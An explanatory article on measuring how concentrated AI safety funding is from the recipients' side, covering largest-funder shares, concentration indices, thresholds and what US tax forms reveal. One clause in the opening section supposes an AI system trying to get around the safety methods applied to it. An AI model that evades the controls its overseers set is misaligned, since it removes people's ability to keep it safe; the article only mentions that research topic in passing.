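# Where AI safety organizations get their money: measuring funding concentration from the recipients' accounts

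## What does it mean to measure funding concentration from the recipients' side?

AI safety organizations work to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most are nonprofits, and much of their philanthropic money originally comes from a few very wealthy people. Funding concentration is the extent to which a field's money comes from few sources. People who estimate it for AI safety usually add up the grants that funders report, which gives a donor-side total, and work out what part of that total came from the largest funder. For a recipient-side measure, the researcher divides the amount each organization received from its largest funder by its total income over the same period. The result is that organization's largest-funder share.

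### The organizations and their income

Some AI safety organizations do technical research, such as Redwood Research, which develops methods meant to keep an AI system safe to use even if the system tries to get around them. METR and Apollo Research are model evaluators, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. The Centre for the Governance of AI is a policy institute. MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) pairs early-career researchers with mentors. BlueDot Impact runs courses that had trained more than 4,500 people by late 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. Others are harder to classify, such as Epoch AI, which mostly collects and publishes data on computing power and model trends.

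Their legal forms vary too. The 2026 grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's older grantmakers, includes universities, ordinary charities and a few companies, such as Apollo Research. It also includes many projects that receive their money through a host charity, as AI Safety Camp does through Ashgro. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is listed as the receiving charity for itself and six other projects, so its total income alone does not show how much any one of the seven had to spend.

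AI safety organizations usually get their income from grants and gifts, which accountants together call contributions. Some also charge fees. Funders who give through Lightcone Commons, a grant round that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, pay 5% on top of their grants, and 3 points of that go to the Commons itself, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Governments also pay for some work. AI Forge, a program of two US federal agencies, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for research on topics such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and control. Some support is not cash. In October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing time that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

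Investment income matters for the few organizations with an endowment, such as the Cooperative AI Foundation, which began with a single $15 million grant, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. Total revenue is the sum of all these kinds of income. The distinction between contributions and total revenue matters because an organization that earns half its revenue from contracts could get all its contributions from one donor and still lose only half its income if that donor left.

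### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest grantmaker in the field. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. Manifund, which runs a platform for small public grants and keeps a running digest of who funds what, puts Coefficient's relevant public grants at about $409 million in 2025, compared with $60 million for the next funder on its list. These figures are best guesses, and Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row.

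The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 and grew out of donations by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its staff call it a "virtual fund" because they organize applications and a changing group of independent assessors, and donors then decide where to give. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding its main round in 2026.

Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises rich donors but also manages its own funds. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organizations in its first nine months. Longview takes no money from frontier AI companies or their founders.

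The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to make fast grants. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, set it up in 2023. The fund reports in Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* that it has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, with roughly one full-time member of staff.

The Long-Term Future Fund began making small grants to individuals and new projects in 2017. EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, closed it in August 2026 and opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place.

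Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Center for Emerging Risk Research and then Polaris Ventures, focuses on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. It provided the Cooperative AI Foundation's $15 million. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million and lists early investments in the AI company Anthropic.

The newest large funder is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in March 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. According to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, that sum covers curing diseases, jobs and community programs as well as what the Foundation calls AI resilience, and the safety of AI models is only one part of AI resilience. By November 2026 the Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.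 Until it does, outsiders are most likely to find them in recipients' own announcements and accounts.

Some organizations both receive and make grants. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and by November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million. A regrant is money that an organization receives and passes on as a grant. Regrants inflate that organization's income, because it cannot spend the money on its own staff and rent.

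### Donor, grantmaker and payer

The word "funder" covers three roles. The donor owns the money, the grantmaker chooses or recommends the grant, and the payer is the legal entity that sends the money. A simple foundation fills all three roles itself, but this is rare in AI safety.

Coefficient's grant investigators work for Coefficient Giving LLC, which makes no grants itself. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the payers include donor-advised funds, a public charity, a separate organization for political and social-welfare work, and the Good Ventures Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants, so the charity appears as the giver. Outside donors who take Coefficient's advice can either pay the grantee themselves or have Coefficient handle the contract and transfer, according to Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*.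 Two organizations funded on the same team's advice may therefore record different funders in their accounts.

Longview's US entity shows how little a payer's records can reveal about a grantmaker. It made about five grants in 2024, worth nearly $455,000 in total, according to *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*, a profile in Impala's database of grantmakers. Longview's advisers directed more than $60 million to AI work the next year, over twice their 2024 figure. The amounts differ so much because Longview has more than one entity and many of its clients pay the organizations directly.

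The opposite mistake is to count one donor twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list shows $104,000 for Epoch AI from Tallinn and $542,000 from Moskovitz. Epoch is also a grantee of Coefficient, a larger grantmaker that Moskovitz's fortune funds. Someone who saw both grantmakers named on a thank-you page would reasonably count two independent sources, although more than four-fifths of the Fund's 2026 money for Epoch comes from Moskovitz.

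Pooled funds add more steps between donor and recipient. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to distribute up to three-quarters of its remaining balance mainly through Lightcone Commons, according to *Closing the LTFF*, where funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. A single grant from that round may combine money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and hundreds of people who originally gave to the Long-Term Future Fund. A pooled fund's administrator can also change. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* pooled money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute ran it until Meridian announced its own closure in 2025, and the Forum, an industry body, has run it since. A research group with a grant from each period dealt with two administrators, though the money came from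 the same backers.

Whether to group funding by donor, grantmaker or payer depends on the concern. The donor is the right unit if the concern is that a fortune will shrink or its owner will lose interest, and the grantmaker is the right unit if it is that one team's opinions determine which research gets done. The payer matters least for either purpose, but its name appears most often in formal records.

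### Two questions that people confuse

How much of the field's money comes from one donor is a separate question from how many organizations would be in trouble if that donor left, but people often treat an answer to the first as if it settled the second.

In a hypothetical field of ten organizations, each with a budget of $10 million, a donor who gives $40 million a year supplies 40% of the money however it is divided. If each organization gets $4 million, all ten lose 40% of their funding when the donor leaves. If the donor instead pays the entire budgets of four organizations, those four lose all their funding and the other six lose none. The common threshold for single-funder dependence is that an organization's largest funder supplies at least half its income. By that threshold, no organization depends on this donor in the first case, and four do in the second.

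Real grants are far more uneven than that. In July 2026 Coefficient announced $160 million for a single organization, Resolution. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure, and EA Funds puts their combined value at just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. In a donor-side total, the Resolution grant counts for more than four times as much as all of the Fund's grants combined. But EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens at all. If a new project has no other backer, its largest-funder share is 100%. The second question also applies to donors other than the field's biggest, because losing a smaller donor can hurt an organization that depends on it. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's first accounts, that donor would have been Macroscopic's predecessor.

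Neither count says how bad the trouble would be. That depends on an organization's reserves, and on whether anyone else would step in.

### Who wants the answer

Coefficient Giving reported that many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If a group refuses to let one funder supply more than half its budget, each new dollar from elsewhere lets it accept about one more dollar from that funder. GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator outside AI safety, limits support from Coefficient and Good Ventures to 20% of its operating expenses, so each outside dollar lets it accept only 25 cents more from them.

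For policy groups, the source of the money can matter as much as the amount. Coefficient's staff argue that it helps a right-of-center group if its donors are visibly on the right too, and that European donors are similarly useful to a group that works on policy in Europe. Coefficient was recruiting other donors in the same article, so it had an interest in making this argument. But it also conceded that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and had blind spots that other donors could correct.

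Donors want to know where their money would make a difference. Longview Philanthropy looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers matching pledges, in which its funders promise to add to what outsiders give. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists making grantees more independent as one aim. Judging whether such a scheme works requires comparing the grantees' income before and after it.

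Critics have different reasons for asking where the money comes from. Campos and Schiff argued in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that relying on a few wealthy donors makes a movement dependent on them and exposes it to the risks they bring. Their example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor whose exchange collapsed in 2022. Their warning is fair, but they did not measure how many organizations the collapse hurt or how badly. A recipient-side measure could supply those figures. Watchdogs such as InfluenceWatch trace the people behind grantmakers, and journalists do similar work on single institutions. For example, a reporter for The Next Web used tax returns to show that the OpenAI nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019.

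Researchers can measure funding concentration from the recipients' side using three kinds of evidence. Tax filings and audited accounts come first, because the law requires many nonprofits to produce them in a common format. In the United States, the main one is Form 990, a yearly public return. The second kind is what organizations choose to publish in annual reports, funder lists and fundraising appeals, where donors' names are often easier to find than the amounts they gave. The third is surveys that ask organizations how much of their budget came from their largest funder. Surveys are the most direct of the three, but they only work if organizations respond.

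## How is dependence on one funder calculated?

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each funder and a column for each organization. Each cell contains the amount that the funder gave the organization over a stated period. The sum of a row is what one funder paid out, and the sum of a column is what one organization received. Donor-side totals are made up of row sums. Researchers on foreign aid use both rows and columns. *Proliferation and fragmentation* (Acharya, de Lima and Moore, 2006) builds an indicator from the rows, showing how thinly each main donor country spreads its aid. The columns show how many donors a recipient country relies on.

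A table like this exists for much of the US charity sector, but it isn't public. Charities that file Form 990 must list their large contributors on a confidential attachment called Schedule B. Duquette, Kanter and Karol (2026), in *"B" is for "Big Gifts"*, used those lists to record how much each donor gave to each charity each year. They published totals by type of donor and type of charity, but not any single organization's shares, so anyone studying AI safety has to fill in the table from other sources.

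### The largest-funder share

Write x(d, i) for the money that funder d gave organization i, and R(i) for the organization's total income over the same period. The funder's share of that organization's income is

s(d, i) = x(d, i) ÷ R(i)

and the largest-funder share, m(i), is the highest value of s(d, i) among all its funders. An organization that received $3 million from one foundation, $1.5 million from another and $500,000 from a crowd of small donors has a largest-funder share of 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

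The largest funder's share doesn't show how the rest of the money is divided. *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) gives an example with two nonprofits that each have revenue of $100. One gets $50, $49 and $1 from its three sources, and the other gets $50, $25 and $25. The largest share is 50% in both cases, but the Hirschman–Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 0.490 for the first nonprofit and 0.375 for the second. *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness* (Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa) explains the index as the probability that two dollars drawn at random came from the same donor. The index lies between the square of the largest share and the largest share itself, so a largest share of 50% means an index between 0.25 and 0.5.

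Counting funders is even simpler, but it can give a very different result. Dreher and colleagues compared such measures for countries that receive aid. In most of Asia, aid looked more fragmented than in Africa and Latin America when measured by the number of donors, but less fragmented when measured by whether a few lead donors dominated. An AI safety group funded by one foundation and two hundred people giving $50 a month each would look very diversified if funders were simply counted. The largest-funder share is the better measure if the worry is that one funder will leave.

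### What to divide by

R(i) above is total revenue. Contributions or spending can replace it, and the choice can decide whether an organization counts as dependent. Suppose an institute receives $4 million from its largest donor, $2 million from other donors, $3 million from contracts and $1 million from investments, and spends $8 million. The largest donor's $4 million equals 67% of the institute's contributions, 50% of its spending and 40% of its total revenue.

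Contributions are the right denominator for questions about fundraising, such as whether the institute has persuaded anyone else to give. But the donor's share of contributions overstates how much of its income the institute would lose if the donor left, because the contracts and investments would still bring in money. Total revenue is better for measuring that loss, and it allows a fair comparison between a group that sells services and one that has only grants.

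Spending is the best base for judging whether the work could continue without a given funder. Without its largest donor, the institute would have $6 million coming in and $8 million of costs, so it would have to cut a quarter of its budget or draw on savings. But income and spending often differ. If a group spends $5 million in a year when one funder gives it $6 million and another gives it $5 million, their shares are 120% and 100%, and the group would count as dependent on each of them at any threshold. Shares of income add up to 100%, except when investment losses reduce total revenue. Whichever base a researcher uses, finding out who pays for the organization's own staff requires subtracting regranted money from both the numerator and the denominator.

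The numerator needs a rule too, because some funders also buy things from the organizations they fund. In a case brought by the University of Cambridge, the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2000) explains how to decide whether public bodies finance a university "for the most part", which would bind it to EU rules on public purchasing. The judges counted research grants and local authority grants for students' tuition. They left out fees for contract research, consultancy and conferences, because the payer gets a service in return. The denominator included all of the university's income, including commercial income.

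If the institute's largest donor had also bought $1 million of its contract work, the donor's share would still be 40% under the Court's rule, but 50% if every payment counted. The judges accepted that contracts can make a body dependent, but likened this to the dependence in any normal commercial relationship. That reasoning suits a law meant to stop public money from steering a university's purchasing, but it suits AI safety less well, because a company that can cancel a large contract with a group that tests its models has power over that group, whatever accountants call the money. A researcher who wants to catch such cases should count all payments from the same source.

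### Where to draw the line

An organization counts as dependent on a single funder if its largest funder's share, m(i), is at least a chosen threshold. The usual threshold is 50%, the point at which the largest funder gives as much as all the others combined.

Thresholds of 75% and 90% identify organizations that would find it much harder to recover from losing their largest funder. An organization that loses this funder keeps a fraction 1 − m of its income, so its other sources would have to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − m) to restore the budget. They would have to double if the funder's share was 50%, quadruple if it was 75%, and grow tenfold if it was 90%. An organization at 50% might recover with a good fundraising year and some cuts, but one at 90% would more or less have to rebuild its funding from scratch.

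All three numbers have precedents, though not all are good ones. Cambridge argued that "for the most part" should mean three-quarters, but the European Court of Justice rejected this because the phrase ordinarily means more than half. "More than half" is slightly stricter than "at least half", and the difference matters in philanthropy because a funder who matches all other gifts dollar for dollar provides exactly 50%. The nonprofit consultancy Bridgespan (2025) reported that most US nonprofits with revenue above $50 million got at least 90% of their funding from one category, such as government. A category can contain hundreds of separate payers, so this finding doesn't show how common it is for a nonprofit to get 90% of its funding from a single funder.

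Any threshold separates organizations that barely differ. At a 50% threshold, a group that gets 51% of its funding from one funder counts as dependent and a group that gets 49% does not, though they face nearly the same risk. Reporting the results at all three thresholds makes it easier to see how much the count depends on the threshold chosen.

### Summarizing many organizations

In a hypothetical field of three organizations, the largest has an income of $18 million, with 40% from donor A and the rest from many smaller donors. The other two are projects with incomes of $1 million each, one funded entirely by donor A and the other entirely by donor B.

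Two of the three organizations, or 67%, are dependent at the 50% threshold. The plain average of the largest-funder shares is (40% + 100% + 100%) ÷ 3, or 80%. The average weighted by revenue is 46%, because the organization with the 40% share has nine-tenths of the total revenue.

The proportion is the figure to use for estimating how many leadership teams would face a crisis if their main funder left. The plain average doesn't depend on a 50% cutoff, but small projects raise it, since any project funded by a single grant has a share of 100%. The revenue-weighted average describes the field's money better than its organizations. If a dollar of income is picked at random, the organization that received it gets, on average, 46% of its income from its largest funder.

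A study's choice of which small projects to include can affect the result more than its choice of formula. If it leaves out organizations with less than $2 million, the proportion of organizations in this field that are dependent on one funder falls from 67% to zero, and the plain average falls from 80% to 40%. The weighted average falls only from 46% to 40%.

### How dependence relates to a donor's share of the field

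In the same field, donor A gave $7.2 million to the biggest organization and $1 million to one of the projects. That is $8.2 million out of $20 million, or 41% of the field's income. The organizations' own percentages lead to the same number. A supplied 40% of an organization with nine-tenths of the field's revenue, 100% of one with a twentieth, and nothing to another with a twentieth:

(0.9 × 40%) + (0.05 × 100%) + (0.05 × 0%) = 41%

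This works for any donor and any field. Let R be the total income of all the organizations, and let w(i) = R(i) ÷ R be organization i's part of it. Donor d's share of the field, S(d), is everything it gave divided by R. Multiplying and dividing each term by R(i) changes nothing, so, summing over all organizations,

S(d) = Σ x(d, i) ÷ R = Σ [R(i) ÷ R] × [x(d, i) ÷ R(i)] = Σ w(i) × s(d, i)

A donor's share of the field's revenue is the average of its shares of each organization's revenue, weighted by that revenue. If the shares are calculated from contributions instead, the weights must be contributions too.

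An inequality follows directly. An organization's largest-funder share is, by definition, at least as high as the share that any particular donor supplies. Multiplying both by w(i) and adding up over all organizations gives

Σ w(i) × m(i) ≥ S(d)

for every donor d, including the largest. The revenue-weighted average of largest-funder shares can never be below the largest donor's share of the field. In the three-organization field it is 46% against 41%, and the project that B pays for accounts for the whole gap of five points. The two figures are equal only when the largest donor is also the largest funder, or tied for largest, of every organization.

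So if one donor supplies 60% of a field's income, the revenue-weighted average must be at least 60%, and we can know this without checking any organization's accounts. But at the 50% threshold, the donor's 60% guarantees only one dependent organization, because a weighted average of 60% requires at least one share of 60% or more. The total number of dependent organizations and the plain average can still vary widely, as two further examples show.

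In the first example, four donors each give $10 million in total to four organizations of equal size. If each donor funds a different organization, all four organizations are 100% dependent on one funder. If each donor splits its money evenly among the four, each organization's largest funder provides 25% of its money, and no organization is dependent at any of the three thresholds. The donor totals are the same in both cases.

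In the second example, one donor gives $60 million to one organization and nothing to twenty others, which have $2 million each. That donor supplies 60% of the field's $100 million, but only 1 of the 21 organizations depends on it. The other twenty may depend on other donors. The plain average of dependence across all 21 organizations is 29% if each of the twenty gets a quarter of its money from each of four donors, and 100% if each has its own sole funder.

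| Who funds whom | Largest donor's share of the field | Organizations dependent at 50% | Plain average | Revenue-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four donors, one organization each | 25% | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Four donors, money spread evenly | 25% | 0 of 4 | 25% | 25% |
| $60 million to one organization, four equal donors for each of the others | 60% | 1 of 21 | 29% | 70% |
| $60 million to one organization, a sole backer for each of the others | 60% | 21 of 21 | 100% | 100% |

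A donor's share of the field's income, S, limits W, the fraction of the field's income received by organizations that depend on that donor. At the 50% threshold, the donor supplies at most all of the dependent organizations' income and less than half of the other organizations' income, so W must be at least 2S − 1. The donor also supplies at least half of the dependent organizations' income, so W cannot exceed 2S. If a donor supplies 60% of the field's income, then organizations with at least 20% of the field's income must depend on it. If a donor supplies 40%, W could be as low as zero or as high as 80%. A donor with $40 million to give to ten organizations with incomes of $10 million each would reach that maximum by giving $5 million to each of eight.

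In the four-donor example, the only thing that changed was how widely each donor spread its money. Aiginger and Davies (2004), in *Industrial Specialisation and Geographic Concentration*, derived an exact relation of this kind for European manufacturing, using a table with industries as rows and countries as columns. They used an entropy index, which converts a set of uneven shares into an equivalent number of equal ones. With donors in place of industries and organizations in place of countries, their result becomes

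funders per organization = organizations per donor × donors in the field ÷ organizations in the field

where each term is an equivalent number, and the first two are typical values weighted by size. When each donor funds one organization, this reads 1 = 1 × 4 ÷ 4. When each donor funds all four, it reads 4 = 4 × 4 ÷ 4. Donor-side totals determine only one of the three terms on the right, the number of donors in the field.

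The two ways of reading the table can show opposite trends. Aiginger and Davies found that between 1985 and 1998 the typical European country became more specialized, going from the equivalent of 58.6 equal-sized industries to 55.2, while the typical industry spread from the equivalent of 7.15 equal-sized countries to 7.32. Similarly, if one donor's giving outgrew the rest, AI safety donors could all spread their grants more widely while the typical organization became more dependent on a single donor.

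### Linked funders

All of these figures depend on what counts as one funder. Suppose two of the four donors who spread their money evenly are a foundation and a donor-advised fund that draw on the same couple's fortune. Each supplies 25% of every organization's income, so together they supply 50%. Counting them as one funder raises the number of dependent organizations from none to all four, and doubles both averages and the largest donor's share of the field to 50%. If each donor had funded a single organization instead, counting the two as one would leave the largest-funder shares at 100%, but the couple would have two organizations depending on them and would supply half of the field's money.

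Merging funders cannot lower the largest funder's share, because the merged share is the sum of the separate ones. A researcher who overlooks links between funders will therefore understate dependence. Merging unrelated funders overstates it, which can happen if a researcher counts a charity that hosts thousands of donor-advised funds as a single funder.

Payers' names can hide these links even among one grantmaker's grants. Open Philanthropy's earliest grants usually came from Good Ventures, as Toner explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, and from mid-2015 most came from a donor-advised fund. The problem is general. Duquette and colleagues found that US charities reported $152 billion in large gifts from foundations and donor-advised funds in 2023, compared with $35 billion directly from individuals and estates.

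Besides being merged with a major donor or counted as a separate funder, a pooled fund can be divided among its donors by tracing each dollar to its origin. For six months from 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $2 for every $1 that others donated to the Long-Term Future Fund, up to $3.5 million, according to *EA Funds organisational update*. Two-thirds of the money in such a match comes from Open Philanthropy. If an organization gets 30% of its income from Open Philanthropy directly and 30% from a pool funded entirely through such a match, its largest-funder share is 30% if the two count as separate funders and 60% if they count as one. Tracing gives 30% plus two-thirds of 30%, or 50%. Tracing shows most accurately whose money the organization receives, but it may understate what the organization would lose if Open Philanthropy left, since some of the other donors may have given only because of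 the match.

How researchers group income can also change a study's conclusions. Chikoto and colleagues measured how diversified 103,701 US nonprofits were, first by dividing their revenue into three or four broad streams and then into seven or thirteen narrower ones. They found no significant relationship between diversification and revenue growth over five years using the broad streams, but found that more diversified nonprofits grew significantly more slowly using the narrow ones. They grouped types of income, such as grants and fees, but grouping funders uses the same arithmetic.

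Anonymous gifts make it unclear which donations to group together as coming from one funder. If an organization gets 30% of its income from one named funder, 10% from another and 60% from anonymous donors, its largest funder's share could be as low as 30% or as high as 90%. The share is 30% if the anonymous money came from many unrelated people, and 90% if it all came from the first funder.

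## What do tax filings and audited accounts reveal about who pays?

A US charity's public tax return gives its income to the dollar but rarely names a donor. It is therefore a reliable source for the denominator of a largest-funder share, but the largest funder's contribution usually has to come from elsewhere. Two attachments to the return can help. Schedule A shows how much of a charity's support comes from the public, which allows readers to calculate an upper limit on what some kinds of donor gave. Charities file Schedule B, a confidential list of large contributors, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, but parts of it are public.

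### Who files, and how late

Charities with revenue under $50,000 publish almost nothing, because they can send the IRS a short notice, Form 990-N, which mainly confirms that they still exist. A new project whose only income is one average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a little over $40,000, would be below that threshold. Charities with revenue under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 can use a shortened return, Form 990-EZ, and larger ones file the full Form 990.

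Public universities don't file tax returns, so an AI safety lab at one of them has no return to check. A project inside a host charity has no return of its own either. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, spent most of 2022 as a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund. For that period, FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* refers readers to the host's return, which also covers the host's other projects. FAR.AI has published its own returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024.

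Returns also arrive late. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies, researchers and civil society groups together on AI policy and safety, signed its 2024 return on November 17, 2025, more than ten months after the year ended. This was on time, because charities have four and a half months to file and can get six more. The IRS then has to release the return. According to the Aspen Institute (2025), releases ran months or even years behind between 2020 and 2023, and some charities that had filed properly were suspected of not filing. Releases are regular again, but an analyst working in late 2026 can expect a reasonably complete set only for 2024, which is too early to show Longview's growth in 2025.

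### The revenue lines

Part VIII of the full form divides income by type. Line 1 covers contributions, with separate entries for membership dues, government grants and gifts from related organizations, and one entry for all other gifts. Line 2 covers fees for services, and later lines cover investment income. Government grants are the only large source that an outsider can reliably identify. In the entry for all other gifts, a $12 million grant from one foundation looks the same as 12,000 gifts of $1,000.

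The revenue lines show whether it matters if a donor's share is measured against contributions or total revenue. METR's 2024 revenue was $13,639,155, of which 99.7% was contributions and the rest investment income, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, its entry in ProPublica's database of nonprofit returns. A donor's share of METR's contributions is therefore nearly the same as its share of total revenue. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* shows contributions of $8.4 million out of $9.0 million in revenue, or 93%, with the rest from investments and other income. If an organization gets less than half its revenue from contributions, no donor can provide half of its total revenue unless that donor also buys services.

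Fees can also help check whether an organization keeps its promises. FAR.AI limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its yearly total. If all its fees came to less than 10%, its consulting work would be within the limit. But a developer's gift would be reported on line 1 with all other gifts, so the return alone couldn't show that FAR.AI had kept to the limit overall.

### Schedule A and the 2% cap

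US law classifies charities as either public charities or private foundations, and private foundations face stricter rules, including on lobbying and dealings with their donors. Schools, hospitals and churches count as public charities regardless of who funds them. Most other charities that rely on donations must pass a public support test, which covers the current year and the four before it, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2026).

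The charity adds up its total support, which includes gifts and investment income but generally leaves out fees from its own programs. The cap for each donor is 2% of that total, and anything a donor gave above the cap is excess. Public support is all contributions minus all the excess. The charity divides public support by total support and passes if the result is at least one-third. A charity with at least 10% can also pass if other facts show that it is publicly supported.

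Suppose an institute had total support of $20 million over five years, with $12 million from one private foundation and the rest from many small donors. The cap allows only $0.4 million of the foundation's money to count as public support. Public support is therefore $8.4 million, or 42% of the total, and the institute comfortably passes the public support test even though one funder supplied 60% of its support.

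Outsiders can see the $11.6 million excess but not how many donors it came from. It could come from two unrelated foundations that each gave $6.2 million, which is $5.8 million over the cap, or from 21 donors who each gave about $950,000.

| Who gave the $20 million | Excess | Public support | Largest giver's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One private foundation $12 million, small donors the rest | $11.6 million | 42% | 60% |
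| Two private foundations $6.2 million each, small donors the rest | $11.6 million | 42% | 31% |
| 21 donors, about $950,000 each | $11.6 million | 42% | 5% |
| One donor-advised fund $12 million, small donors the rest | $0 | 100% | 60% |

The figures still put upper and lower limits on how much the largest donor subject to the cap gave. That donor can have given at most the whole excess plus one cap, which here is $12 million. Every donor over the cap adds a full $0.4 million to public support, so the $8.4 million total can include at most 21 such donors. The largest donor's share is smallest if the excess is divided equally among 21 donors, which puts it at just under 5%.

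Partnership on AI's 2024 return reported total support of $35.0 million from 2020 to 2024, excess of $15.0 million and public support of 52.39%. The cap was about $701,000, so the largest capped donor gave at least $1.3 million, or 4% of total support, and at most $15.7 million, or 45%. No company, individual or private foundation can therefore have supplied half the organization's support over those five years. The cap doesn't apply to public charities or governments, so one of them could have supplied half, but little more. The figures also don't rule out dependence on one donor in a single year, because $15.7 million is more than the organization received in any of the five.

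The range is wide because the charity doesn't disclose the list of donors used to calculate the excess. The IRS tells charities not to file this list, since it might become public, but prints a sample in its instructions. The sample charity has total support of $600,000 and six donors over the cap, with a combined excess of $127,000. From that total, an outsider would conclude that the largest donor gave at most $139,000, or 23% of total support. The list shows that the largest donor, a foundation, gave $80,000, or 13%.

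Passing the test is weak evidence of independence. Leff (2026), in *Getting Donor-Advised Funds Regulation Right*, gives the example of a charity with $1 million of support that passes even though one donor supplied $686,000 of it. Under the 10% version of the test, by the same arithmetic, a single donor could supply 92%.

Many young AI safety organizations don't yet report a public support percentage, because a charity in its first five tax years ticks a box instead of calculating one. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 equaled that year's surplus, which means the legal entity started the year with no net assets. If 2024 was its first tax year, its first public support percentage will be on its 2029 return, filed in 2030.

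Charities may also leave out "unusual grants", which are large, unexpected gifts from outsiders that would otherwise endanger their status. Excluding these gifts from both total support and public support makes the percentage higher than the charity's actual income would suggest. But the charity must list the amount of each one, without the donor's name, in a public part of Schedule A. This list is worth checking early because it is one of the few places on a public return that shows a single donor's gift as a separate number.

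Charities with substantial fee income can use a different test, in Part III of the schedule, where they subtract everything they received from insiders and substantial contributors instead of only the part above a cap. That figure combines gifts from board members and major donors, so it needs the same caution.

### Money that arrives through a donor-advised fund

If the foundation's $12 million had come through a donor-advised fund, the institute would have reported no excess and its public support would have been 100% instead of 42%, even though it would have depended just as much on the same people. This is because the fund's sponsor is a public charity, and gifts from publicly supported charities count in full as public support.

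Leff describes an extreme case in which a donor puts $1 million into a donor-advised fund and then recommends that the sponsor send it to a charity the donor set up and controls. The charity reports 100% public support, although all its money came from one person. Leff considers this a loophole that lets donors escape the rules on private foundations, and says it is unclear how many use it. Some large sponsors have policies meant to prevent it.

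Schedule A can understate funding concentration even when nobody is abusing the rules. On a Coefficient Giving grantee's Schedule A, money from the Good Ventures Foundation is subject to the cap, while money that arrives through donor-advised funds may count in full, even if all of it comes from the same fortune. A large excess is therefore good evidence that at least one capped donor gave a lot, but a small excess, or none, is hardly evidence of anything because so much of the field's money passes through intermediaries.

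In *Notice 2017-73* (2017), the IRS considered fixing this with a rule requiring charities to attribute a gift from a donor-advised fund to the person who had put the money in. The $12 million would again have counted as one donor's gift, and the institute would have been back at 42%. The proposal would also have required charities to treat all anonymous gifts from a sponsor as coming from one person. This would have stopped big donors from hiding behind anonymity, but it would also have counted many unrelated anonymous donors as a single large one.

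The rule never took effect. The government's list of tax projects for 2024–25 included guidance on the question, but the 2025–26 list did not, and EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan includes various projects* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether work on it will continue. According to KPMG (2025), the government said it left projects off because they didn't fit the categories chosen for that year's resources. The Schedule A instructions of January 2026 still exempt gifts from publicly supported charities from the cap. In April 2026 the IRS asked the public to suggest projects for the 2026–27 list (*Internal Revenue Bulletin*, 2026), so the idea could return.

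A separate set of rules, easily confused with this one, concerns which payments from donor-advised funds incur a tax. It was still a proposal in May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*.

### Schedule B

Schedule B contains almost exactly the data needed to measure funding concentration from the recipient's side. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) require charities to list everyone who gave them $5,000 or more during the year, counting only gifts of at least $1,000. Each entry shows the contributor's name and address, the total for the year, and whether the gift was in cash. Foundations, companies and other charities count as contributors, and most charities must also list governments.

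A charity that passes the one-third test can raise its threshold for listing donors from $5,000 to 2% of its contributions for the year, if that is higher. With contributions of $700,000, it would list only donors who gave more than $14,000. This makes no difference to someone looking for the largest funder, because a donor who supplies a large part of the budget will be listed either way.

Public charities don't have to disclose their donors' names and addresses to anyone but the IRS, which must remove identifying details before it releases a return. Private foundations' contributor lists are public. So if a charity fails the public support test because one donor gave nearly everything, and becomes a private foundation, it must disclose that donor's name. The donor can avoid this by giving through a donor-advised fund, because the charity then passes the test.

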